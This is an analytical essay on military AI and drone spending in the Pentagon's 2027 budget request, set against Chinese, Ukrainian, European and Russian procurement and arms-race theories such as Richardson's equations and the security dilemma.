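The drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over the Replicator programme. The Biden administration announced Replicator in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator's managers also had to deal with jamming. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced contracts for software to keep Replicator's drones connected when links fail.

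DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the 2027 request would give it $54.6 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the increase at 24,070 per cent. Mandatory funding makes up $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, of the requested amount.

That percentage greatly exaggerates the growth in drone spending, because the armed services were already buying drones through their own budgets. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* offers a better comparison. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2026. For 2027, officials described a total of about $74.6 billion, which also includes some munitions. That total is about four and a half times the 2026 request, if the categories are roughly the same.

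The annual rate of spending would probably rise by less than that. The Department of War calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment", and reconciliation money usually stays available longer than ordinary appropriations. Spread evenly over four years, it would come to $13.4 billion a year, the same as the 2026 request for autonomous systems, though the services' own spending would be additional.

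Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of Pentagon comptroller, told reporters that the department put so much of DAWG's money in the mandatory request because it wanted flexibility over when to commit the money, a one-time increase, and room to respond to fast-changing technology. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters alongside him, cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale" and said that the technology now changes in weeks. In their published remarks, the two men emphasised cost, numbers and speed, and did not mention jamming.

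### What Congress has done with the request

The administration chose reconciliation because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans could pass it without Democratic support, but only if they agreed among themselves. Doubts appeared within weeks. Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) reported in May that the Senate Armed Services chairman hoped to see the bill enacted in November, later than the defence industry wanted. In June the Republicans who chair the Senate Appropriations Committee and its defence subcommittee said they did not believe reconciliation would happen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*.

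The House Budget Committee advanced a much smaller framework in July, with $60 billion for the Pentagon, about a sixth of the request, and $13 billion for intelligence, according to Alabama Daily News. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted the money to replace munitions and pay for operations in Venezuela and Iran. Sivak and Touchberry (2026) reported in *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* that some Senate Republicans thought the sum was too small.

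Rogers said on 18 November at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the $350 billion defense reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (The Hill, *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is ‘not gonna happen’*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), any bill that did pass would have to be "skinnied down" to fill the gap left by Venezuela and Iran. Democrats had just won the House and will take control on 3 January 2027, after which Republicans can no longer pass a reconciliation bill alone.

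Congress has been more cautious about DAWG in the ordinary appropriations bills. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defence bill 34 to 27 on 24 June, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The bill would provide the $1 billion in discretionary money that the Pentagon requested for DAWG. The Senate Armed Services Committee's separate defence policy bill would limit DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier laws required.

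On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft defence bill. According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the draft would provide through the base budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory money. The senators moved very different shares of each programme's funding into the base budget. Golden Dome, in the table below, is a planned missile shield for the United States.

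| Programme | Mandatory request ($ billion) | In the Senate draft's base budget ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year munitions contracts | 43.4 | 40.6 | 93% |
| Golden Dome | 17.5 | 9.4 | 54% |
| DAWG | 53.6 | 3.0 | 6% |

The draft contains $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including the additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for a joint task force that defends against drones. If DAWG also kept the $1 billion in the original discretionary request, it would have about $4 billion. That is only 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted but almost 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget. The committee spread the drone money across the armed services, so DAWG might not control all of it.

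The senators objected mainly to one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that weapons production needs predictable annual funding, and notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. But the senators also showed that they thought munitions more urgent than DAWG, by moving 93 per cent of the munitions request and 6 per cent of DAWG's. Missile stocks had run low in the war with Iran, while DAWG was a young organisation that would have struggled to spend $54.6 billion quickly.

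Congress had still not agreed on a full-year defence budget by 3 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that existing funding was due to expire on 11 December and that the Senate majority leader had filed a procedural motion to advance a bill combining stopgap funding with the annual defence policy bill. Todd Harrison, a budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the $1.15 trillion base budget for national defence, which includes some spending outside the Pentagon.

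A stopgap generally continues funding at the previous year's rate. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House suggested extending the stopgap to 31 March. Unless Congress made an exception, DAWG would receive about $113 million over the first half of fiscal 2027 at its 2026 rate. An analyst who treated the request as spending would count $54.6 billion in Pentagon spending for the whole year.

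### Electronic warfare, satellites and sensors

If fear of losing information drives American spending, it should also show up in what the Pentagon pays for jammers, protected links and satellites. The Army's budget for electronic warfare and signals intelligence is $444 million, less than a hundredth of the request for AI infrastructure. That is far from the American total, because the Navy and Air Force pay for their own jammers, fighters carry electronic-warfare equipment that their budget lines don't list separately, and some programmes are secret. The Army's figure also covers listening to foreign signals, which armies do in peacetime.

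Satellite communications would receive much more, about $8.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service lists $5.59 billion in discretionary funding and $3.05 billion in mandatory funding. The mandatory part closely matches a request for the "backbone" of the Space Data Network, a large group of low-orbit satellites that pass data to one another. The Department of War describes it as providing "resilient, high-volume, low-latency communications". Such a network can route data around a lost satellite, which would help in a war against an opponent that attacks links. But its capacity and speed would be good reasons to buy it even without interference.

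The largest line in the department's space request is $7.7 billion to expand a satellite radar system that tracks aircraft. Congress has tried to save the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft that the Pentagon wanted to stop funding, and the House Appropriations Committee would add about $1.55 billion for it. Congress and the Pentagon both want to detect enemy aircraft from far away, but they disagree about whether satellites or crewed aircraft should do it. Neither option depends on how much the Pentagon spends on AI.

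House appropriators would cut discretionary money for satellite communications by 9 per cent, to $5.07 billion, and money for navigation and timing satellites by 17 per cent, to $1.04 billion. The navigation cut is partly a response to the Space Force cancelling a contract for the GPS control system. Such cuts may reflect programme delays rather than doubts about the threat of jamming, so they are weak evidence that legislators care little about it.

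Satellites and protected radios are also substitutes for autonomy, as they were for General Hyten after the 2020 war game and for Ukraine after the Starshield cut-off. The requests suggest a similar preference, with nearly twice as much for satellite communications ($8.6 billion) as for software that lets autonomous systems work together ($4.5 billion). Jamming may therefore drive a lot of spending, but not much of the spending on AI.

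### Sorting the lines by reason

The eight lines of the $102.5 billion request can be sorted by how closely their stated purpose relates to jamming or other attempts to deny information. A line counts as justified by denial only if the Pentagon gives denial as a reason for it. It counts as consistent with denial if the purchase could help a force facing jamming but the Pentagon gives another reason or none. The justifications for the remaining lines would be just as strong against an opponent with no jammers.

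None of the eight lines meets the first test. The public justifications never mention jamming, electronic warfare or the loss of satellite navigation. The closest reference is a promise to supply autonomous systems "under contested conditions", which could mean jamming but applies at least as well to missile attacks on depots.

Four budget lines are consistent with denial: drone purchases, counter-drone defences, contested logistics and collaborative autonomy. Together they are worth $49.3 billion, or 48 per cent of the section. Another $50.8 billion, or 50 per cent, goes to AI infrastructure, force generation and the pace-setting projects, which have other justifications. The last 2 per cent is the classified deterrence line, which nobody can assign to either group from public documents.

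The result depends heavily on which doubtful lines one includes. Each row of the next table adds one more to the total.

| Lines counted as a response to denial | Total ($ billion) | Share of the $102.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 4% |
| Also drone purchases | 21.4 | 21% |
| Also counter-drone defences | 35.8 | 35% |
| Also contested logistics | 49.3 | 48% |
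| Also the classified line | 51.7 | 50% |

Collaborative autonomy has the strongest case for inclusion. It would pay for "intent-based tasking", in which an operator gives a group of drones a goal and they work out the details. Such a group needs fewer messages from its operator and can keep working longer if a jammer cuts the link. But the drones have to communicate with each other to coordinate, so the same software may let the jammer attack those links too.

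Counting the whole purchase line would overstate the total because most of a drone's price goes on its airframe, motors, battery and warhead. In Ukraine, a $100 guidance module on a $500 drone accounts for one-sixth of the combined cost. If the same were true of American purchases, guidance would account for about $2.8 billion of the $16.9 billion. Adding collaborative autonomy brings the total to $7.3 billion, or 7 per cent of the section. This is a rough estimate, since American drones cost far more than Ukrainian ones and their costs may be split differently. Some of the guidance would also be worth buying without any jamming.

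Many counter-drone defences are jammers, so this budget line may fund electronic attack. Jamming could give an adversary a reason to make its drones autonomous, but the resulting demand for AI would appear in the adversary's budget. If the United States bought interceptors to stop drones that jamming no longer stops, it would be responding to enemy autonomy. The department doesn't publish how the spending is split between jammers and interceptors.

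The choice of where to count AI infrastructure matters most, because moving that one line would change the result by 45 percentage points. The line includes containerised field computers, which could keep running AI models after a force lost its connection to a distant data centre. The Pentagon's 2020 spectrum strategy had asked for systems that could keep working when links failed. The department does not say how much the field computers would cost. If they accounted for a tenth of the line, or $4.6 billion, they would add between four and five percentage points to any row of the table.

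Adding the Army's electronic-warfare budget and satellite communications brings the total to $111.6 billion. Even if both lines were entirely a response to jamming or denial, they would make up only 8 per cent of that total, and the budget does not list either as AI spending.

Public justifications could understate the role of jamming because details of the drone programme are classified and a short overview has little room for technical reasons. Officials also drew on the war in Ukraine, where jamming has shaped almost every drone in use. Yet the same overview describes the Space Data Network as "resilient", so officials were willing to mention such qualities in public when they thought it would help, but they wrote about efficiency when they described AI infrastructure.

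### Requirements in contracts

In July 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 "strike kits". Each kit contains a small computer and software that can keep a drone on its target despite jamming, so the contract is a clear case of jamming leading to spending on AI. It covers more than three times as many units as the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024. At roughly $1,500 each, the kits cost at least fifteen times as much as the guidance modules from The Fourth Law, but they also include the drone's flight computer.

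The Pentagon's contracts for AI that analyses data are much larger. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling on a contract with Palantir for Maven, the targeting software later used against Iran, to almost $1.3 billion, 26 times the value of Auterion's contract. That summer it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of their most advanced models. These figures are the most the government may spend, and actual payments can be much lower. The contracts would make sense even for a force with perfect communications, so they don't show that electronic warfare is driving the investment.

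The reconciliation law of July 2025 is a useful check because Congress passed it. It provided $145 million for AI to enable one-way attack drones and naval systems. Such software could keep a weapon useful after its communications link fails. The sum was about 0.1 per cent of the roughly $152 billion the law provided for national defence, by the Congressional Research Service's total. Other parts of the law also funded drones and AI, so the $145 million is not a complete count.

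### Chinese procurement notices

China publishes a total for defence spending but no equivalent of the American budget lines. Researchers have instead read notices in which the PLA invites bids or announces contract winners. Most of this work comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

The first large study, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, just under 1 per cent of China's official defence budget at the time. Autonomous vehicles accounted for about a third of the contracts, followed by intelligence and surveillance. Information and electronic warfare together made up less than a tenth.

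On those figures, electronic warfare was a minor part of Chinese military AI in 2020, but the notices probably undercount it. The PLA does not publish its most sensitive purchases, and a jammer designed to defeat a particular American radar would be among them. Predictive maintenance, which uses data to forecast when equipment will fail, is much less sensitive and so more likely to appear. The percentages also count contracts rather than money, so an expensive jammer would count the same as a cheap drone. And a contract for an autonomous vehicle could be a response to jamming, just as the American budget lines for drones could be.

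A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The difference between this count and the earlier 343 does not measure growth in AI purchases, because the later study covered two full years and used different sources and search terms.

The 2025 study is more useful for showing who supplies the PLA. The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned defence companies and research institutes, but most of the 338 organisations that won at least two were newer suppliers with no obvious state ownership. *Harnessed Lightning* had also found many private suppliers, most of them founded after 2010. The PLA was therefore buying from a commercial technology industry that had grown for other reasons, which supports the view that cheap and capable civilian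 AI made the purchases possible. Because a private company can sell software for resisting jamming as easily as software for maintaining trucks, the suppliers' ownership does not show why the PLA wanted these products.

Requests for bids are better evidence of motive because the buyer has to describe the problem. Probasco and colleagues found that these requests emphasized American strengths at sea and in space, but also sought software to combine sensor data and support decisions. In the terms used for the American budget, tools for finding ships and satellites would help the PLA gain information, while decision software would be useful against any opponent. But a request is only evidence of what a unit wants. The PLA may reject every bid or receive a product that doesn't work, and the notices seldom make the outcome clear.

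An ideal study would follow the same PLA units over several years, record the value of each contract, and separate equipment that has to work under jamming from other equipment. This gets harder each year because Chinese authorities have restricted foreign access to some procurement databases and can remove notices that attract attention.

### Ukraine's drone market and grants

Ukraine's budget provides a more direct link between jamming and purchases, because its forces use what they buy within weeks. In March 2025 its defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias (about $2.7 billion), or around $600 per drone. At The Fourth Law's prices, fitting every drone with a guidance module would have taken 8 to 17 per cent of that money. The ministry's plan did not specify what share of the drones would carry one.

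Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, pays for earlier stages of development. In its first two years it awarded about 500 grants worth some 1.3 billion hryvnias, or roughly $31 million. The average grant, about $60,000, can pay for a prototype and some tests but not a factory. The grants cover drones, ground robots, jammers and AI, and one project can fall into several categories, so totals by category would mix spending on jamming with spending on resisting it.

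Brave1 also runs an online market for military units. Under a related scheme, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them on drones and other equipment. Their choices are unusually good evidence of what soldiers value, because a crew that picks a guidance module gives up something else. The orders could therefore help test how much jamming drives demand for modules, but if they were published, Russia would learn which of its jammers work.

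The points may also distort crews' choice of equipment. A crew earns more for some targets than for others and needs clear video to prove a hit, so it may prefer equipment that helps it film the result. A count of the ministry's contracts alone would also miss equipment that foreign donors supply to Ukrainian units, such as Auterion's kits, because it doesn't appear as a Ukrainian purchase.

### European spending

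European governments rarely separate AI from electronic warfare in their defence spending. The European Union's SAFE programme, agreed in 2025, offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for joint purchases. Its list of eligible equipment puts "artificial intelligence and electronic warfare" in a single category. Officials evidently see the two as related, but a combined total is of little use for measuring whether one drives the other.

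The European Defence Fund publishes descriptions of the projects it supports, so its spending is easier to examine. It has about €1 billion a year for research and development. EU members spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, so the fund's annual budget equals only about 0.3 per cent of their defence spending. Its projects must involve companies from several countries, and governments may choose them partly to share work among their industries.

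Some individual purchases show motive more clearly. In February 2025, the German company Helsing announced that it would build 6,000 HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine. Resistance to jamming is central to how Helsing markets the HX-2. The company says the drone's onboard software can find and follow a target without a signal or constant data link, which is a longer-range form of terminal guidance. The announcement did not give a price, so the purchase can't be added to a spending total.

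As part of its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors to weapons and use AI to speed up decisions. It also announced a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead work on electronic warfare. The web would make British forces more dependent on their communications links, which the new command would help to defend. Ministers may have set up the command partly because they wanted the web, in which case spending on AI would be creating demand for electronic warfare.

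### Russian spending

Russia's budget is the hardest to use. Its 2025 budget set aside about 13.5 trillion roubles for national defence, but the government classifies most of the detail, along with close to a third of all federal spending. Civilian drone and AI programmes publish more, and some of their money supports products the army can use. Counting these programmes as military spending would overstate Russia's investment in weapons, but leaving them out would understate it.

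Wreckage can reveal some of the spending that Russia's budget conceals. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can search for targets by itself and navigate by camera. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines. Public prices for such parts allow a rough estimate of what Russia spends on autonomy. If Russia paid $500 for each computer and fitted 30,000 drones a year, the hardware would cost $15 million. Sanctions probably raise the price, and the estimate leaves out software and testing, but even ten times that amount would be about 0.1 per cent of Russia's defence budget.

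## Theories and statistics of arms races applied to information advantage

Budgets show what each state buys, but not how much of it is a response to a rival. If two countries both spend more on military AI, they may be reacting to each other or taking advantage of the same cheap commercial software. Theorists have worked on this problem for about a century. Their models show what would have to be true for a contest over information to keep pushing spending up, though they cannot reveal anyone's motives.

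### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the resulting model. The arms of two rival countries are x and y, and t is time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. Richardson called −ax "fatigue", because the more a country spends, the harder it is to spend more. The constant g, which he called "grievance", covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's arms. For military AI, g would include cheap commercial software, a shortage of soldiers and the wish for prestige. In the second equation, lx, −by and h are the same terms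 for the other country.

Suppose x and y are the two countries' yearly spending in billions of dollars, both fatigue terms are 0.5, and both grievance terms are 10. The outcome depends on how strongly the countries react to each other.

| Reaction terms (k and l) | ab | kl | Where each country's spending settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | $20 billion |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | $100 billion |
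| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.2025 | $200 billion |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.3025 | Never |

Spending stabilizes only if the product of the two countries' fatigue terms (ab) exceeds the product of their reaction terms (kl). With fatigue terms of 0.5 and reaction terms of 0.4, each country spends $100 billion, four-fifths of it because of the rival. Raising the reaction terms to 0.45 doubles spending. At 0.55, reaction outweighs fatigue and spending keeps rising.

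Because the condition depends on the product of k and l, one country can react strongly without starting a runaway race if the other reacts weakly. With reaction terms of 0.8 and 0.2, which have the same product as two terms of 0.4, spending settles at about $144 billion and $78 billion. If the United States responded sharply to Chinese jamming while China bought AI mainly for its own reasons, both budgets could rise and then level off.

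### Why the model is hard to test

Richardson compared his model with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in spending as support for it. But Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of a powerful arms industry at home, or because both countries are responding to a third. In the example above, doubling both grievance terms from 10 to 20 doubles spending from $100 billion to $200 billion, although neither country has become more sensitive to the other. A breakthrough in commercial AI could raise spending in the same way.

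Researchers can also choose what x and y measure. Smith's options include total spending, its share of national income and warhead counts. The exchange rate used to compare two countries can also change the answer. Last year's budget usually predicts this year's very well, which leaves little for the rival's budget to explain. If one version of the model fails, researchers can try others until one fits.

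Data on military AI spending are also incomplete. China publishes no yearly figure, and the American figures change with the definition of AI. The two sides may also be buying different things. Smith mentions the historical race between castle builders and the makers of siege equipment, and a contest between jammers and self-guiding drones is similarly asymmetric. Comparing only the two countries' AI budgets would not show this asymmetry.

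Even with good data, it might take decades to tell whether an arms race will stabilize. If two countries each start at $20 billion, reaction terms of 0.45 add about $9 billion to each budget in the first year, and terms of 0.55 add about $11 billion. Only the lower terms lead to a stable level of spending, but an ordinary budget dispute could hide the $2 billion difference.

According to Smith, most surveys of the statistical work find little evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan were the most promising case. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 seemed to follow a steady pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern broke down around the time both openly became nuclear powers.

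### The security dilemma

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained why leaders who do think carefully may still arm against each other. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A country that wants only to defend its trade needs a strong navy, but that navy can also blockade its neighbours.

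Jervis argued that two conditions determine how bad the security dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, each reaction is smaller than the increase that caused it. Suppose every $100 million of new weapons prompts a response of $40 million. The increases run $100 million, $40 million, $16 million and so on, and add up to about $167 million. If every response were larger than the last, the increases would never stop.

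The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons without alarming others. The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell the weapons apart, because even a state with no wish to expand has to buy forces that threaten its neighbours.

Electronic warfare can favour either the defender or the attacker. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, argues that defenders on land may have the advantage in the electromagnetic spectrum. They can communicate by fibre-optic cable and run their jammers from the national power grid, while attackers have to move, which makes them easier to detect. But he adds that even a brief advantage in the spectrum can let an attacker disable air defences and then launch a much more destructive air attack.

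The war in Ukraine has weakened part of Hammes's argument, because attacking drones now trail fibre-optic cables too. The offence-defence balance also differs between a single engagement and a whole campaign. A portable jammer may protect a vehicle from a radio-controlled drone, which favours defence, but an air force that jams radars for an hour may destroy them permanently, which favours offence. Townsend (2020) applies Jervis's two conditions to space weapons and also assesses the balance separately at different levels of warfare.

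Offensive and defensive systems are also hard to tell apart. A buried cable threatens nobody, and a large fixed antenna that filters out jamming around an airport is almost as harmless, but the same kind of antenna in a missile helps it reach its target. A truck-mounted jammer can protect a city from drones or cover an advancing army, much as anti-aircraft missiles covered Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Software makes the problem worse because a satellite can photograph a jammer, but not the program that determines whether it blocks a drone's controls or an air-defence radar.

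### Secrecy and overestimates

A clever jamming method loses much of its value once a force uses it, because the enemy can record the signal and look for a countermeasure. Forces therefore keep their best methods for a serious war. Rivals cannot count these methods as they would count tanks, so they have to guess what a force has.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that a state may invest too much if it overestimates its rival. They give the example of Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

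Richardson's equations show how costly such mistakes can be. If two countries with reaction terms of 0.4 overestimate each other by 20 per cent, each behaves as if its term were 0.48, and spending settles at $500 billion instead of $100 billion. An overestimate of 25 per cent raises the term to 0.5, and spending never settles. If both underestimate by 20 per cent, spending falls only to about $56 billion. Overestimates therefore raise spending more than equal underestimates lower it, and military planners have more reason to overestimate, since underestimating an enemy could lose a war.

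The effect on AI is less certain. A planner who fears unknown jamming methods could buy autonomous weapons, which work regardless of the method used, but could also buy cable, spare satellites or more missiles.

### Dependence on networks and the first strike

Relying on networks makes a force more effective, but also more helpless if the networks fail. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox and argues that it gives both sides in a crisis a reason to attack first. The weaker side cannot win unless it disables the stronger side's networks at the start. The stronger side knows this and may want to destroy the weapons that threaten its networks before the enemy can use them.

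Schneider illustrates the paradox with the SA-3, an old Soviet air-defence missile. Its advertised chance of destroying a target was about 50 per cent with analogue equipment and 72 to 99 per cent after a digital upgrade. The upgraded system can counter jamming automatically, but it has software and network connections that an enemy can attack. Crews who rely on its clear displays may also lose the skill to notice when the picture is false. A force that tries to protect itself from jamming can thus become more dependent on software.

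Backups for military networks reduce the temptation to strike first. Suppose a country's leaders score peace at 90 points, a war they start themselves at 80, and a war that begins with the loss of their networks at 30. They do better by striking first if they think the chance of an enemy attack is greater than one in six. If their forces can still fight reasonably well without networks, raising the score for being attacked first to 60, the threshold rises to one in three.

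Schneider similarly distinguishes forces that are "digitally enabled", which can fall back on older methods, from those that are "digitally dependent", which cannot. She considers the enabled kind the most stable. In a later article, she adds that greater centralisation and dependence on data could make war more likely.

Military AI can therefore lower or raise an enemy's incentive to jam first. Terminal guidance lowers it, while software that connects every sensor and launcher through a few data centres raises it. A budget that groups both under "AI" gives little indication of whether the spending makes a crisis safer.

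Schneider wrote mainly about cyberattacks, and her argument fits jamming less well. The effects of jamming usually end when the jammer stops transmitting, so the advantage is short unless missiles or aircraft exploit it at once. Her closest historical case is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which Japan launched partly because an American oil embargo threatened to leave its navy without fuel. The case shows that dependence can push a state towards war, but Japan also had imperial ambitions that a backup oil supply would not have removed.

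### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Rivals can also compete by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team's payoff is zero.

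A team that builds a working AI gets 1 point. If another team does so, it gets 1 minus e, where e stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. With µ set at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
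|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk when two teams are closely matched. Suppose two bitter rivals have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25 per cent risk. If both know both figures, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, the size of its lead, because at any higher level the other team would cut its own safety to win. The risk rises to 70 per cent. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6, however, the same knowledge removes the risk. The leader sees that it is far ahead and takes every precaution, whereas without that knowledge it would run a 10 per cent risk.

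Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, so a small lead only improves a state's chances of winning. They found that publishing everyone's capabilities makes a race more dangerous than keeping them private only if small leads are very decisive. When the outcome is more uncertain, publishing them usually makes the race safer.

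*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

These models fit a race for one decisive technology better than they fit jamming. An army that finds a good way to resist jamming may lead for a few weeks or months before it loses that lead and has to try again. The contest has no fixed end point, and most failures hurt the side that made the mistake or the people near the weapon, rather than every country equally.

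There is still an incentive to cut corners. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes how the Pentagon rushed the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, testers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. A funding deadline caused this rush without any rival, and fear of a rival could add to such pressure. Secretary Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", according to Lawfare.

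### Weapons that nobody can recall

When jamming cuts a weapon's link, its operator can no longer call it back. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but its crew chooses the aim point before firing, while an autonomous drone may choose a target after it has lost contact.

How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies without a link. Suppose an army launches 60 drones an hour and its government then agrees to a ceasefire. If each drone uses terminal guidance for its last 15 seconds, usually none will be beyond recall when the order arrives. If each spends 53 minutes crossing occupied territory without a link, about 53 will be beyond recall. Some of them may attack after the ceasefire begins, and the other side will have no easy way to know that nobody ordered them to.

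Designers can program a drone to turn back or destroy itself when it loses contact, but then an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. They can confine it to a certain area, but a false signal can lead it outside that area if it relies on satellite navigation. A time limit is harder to manipulate, although it also limits the drone's range.

A separate recall signal might avoid some of this conflict between safety and resistance to jamming. Video needs millions of bits a second, while an order to abort needs only a few dozen bits. Sending a message a thousand times more slowly over the same band lets the receiver tolerate about a thousand times as much jamming. The drone in the opening example loses its control link 1.6 km from a jammer, but it could receive a recall signal sent this slowly to within about 50 metres of the jammer. The signal would need strong encryption to stop the enemy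 from forging the order, and hills could still block it.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons partly addressed this problem by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not choose new targets after losing communications. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has already marked meets that rule, but one that searches a road for targets by itself does not. Jamming therefore gives militaries the strongest reason for autonomy when people have the least control over it.

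The need for speed is a separate reason to give machines control. Scharre warns that each side may automate more decisions to keep up with the other, until leaders can no longer follow or stop the fighting. A better radio link could restore contact with a weapon, but a commander with two seconds to decide would still have too little time.

### Is this an arms race?

Scharre accepts these dangers but denies that there is an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in arms races at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25.

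By that standard, Scharre argued, military AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. One estimate put American spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He also pointed out that AI is a general technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon.

The 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure, about 3 per cent of the Pentagon's total request. This is more than nine times the 2020 estimate, which would mean growth of about 37 per cent a year. If the Pentagon spread the money over four years, the rate would fall to about 13 per cent, or perhaps 9 per cent after inflation, which is close to Wallace's threshold. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figure covers research and the 2027 figure mostly covers computing centres.

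But the whole $46 billion is in the mandatory request, most of which Congress seems unlikely to grant. Without the mandatory money, the Pentagon's total request is only about 9 per cent above the 2026 level before adjusting for inflation. In a more recent interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget and called the contest with China an "adoption competition", in which the organisation that uses the technology better will win. His objection still applies to the money Congress has approved, but no longer to what the Pentagon wants.

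Wallace's definition also requires the rival's military spending to be growing abnormally fast. China's official defence budget has risen by about 7 per cent a year recently, which is above his normal range but below his threshold for an arms race, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much goes to AI. It is also unclear whether the American increase is a response to China, since the case made in the Pentagon's own AI strategy is based mainly on commercial progress.

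Growth rates are an imperfect test for an arms race. In Richardson's model, two countries that start at $20 billion with reaction terms of 0.45 increase their spending by an average of 16 per cent a year for a decade, but their spending eventually levels off. With terms of 0.55, spending never levels off, but its growth eventually slows to about 5 per cent a year. Under Wallace's threshold, the stable pair would count as racing and the unstable pair would eventually count as normal.

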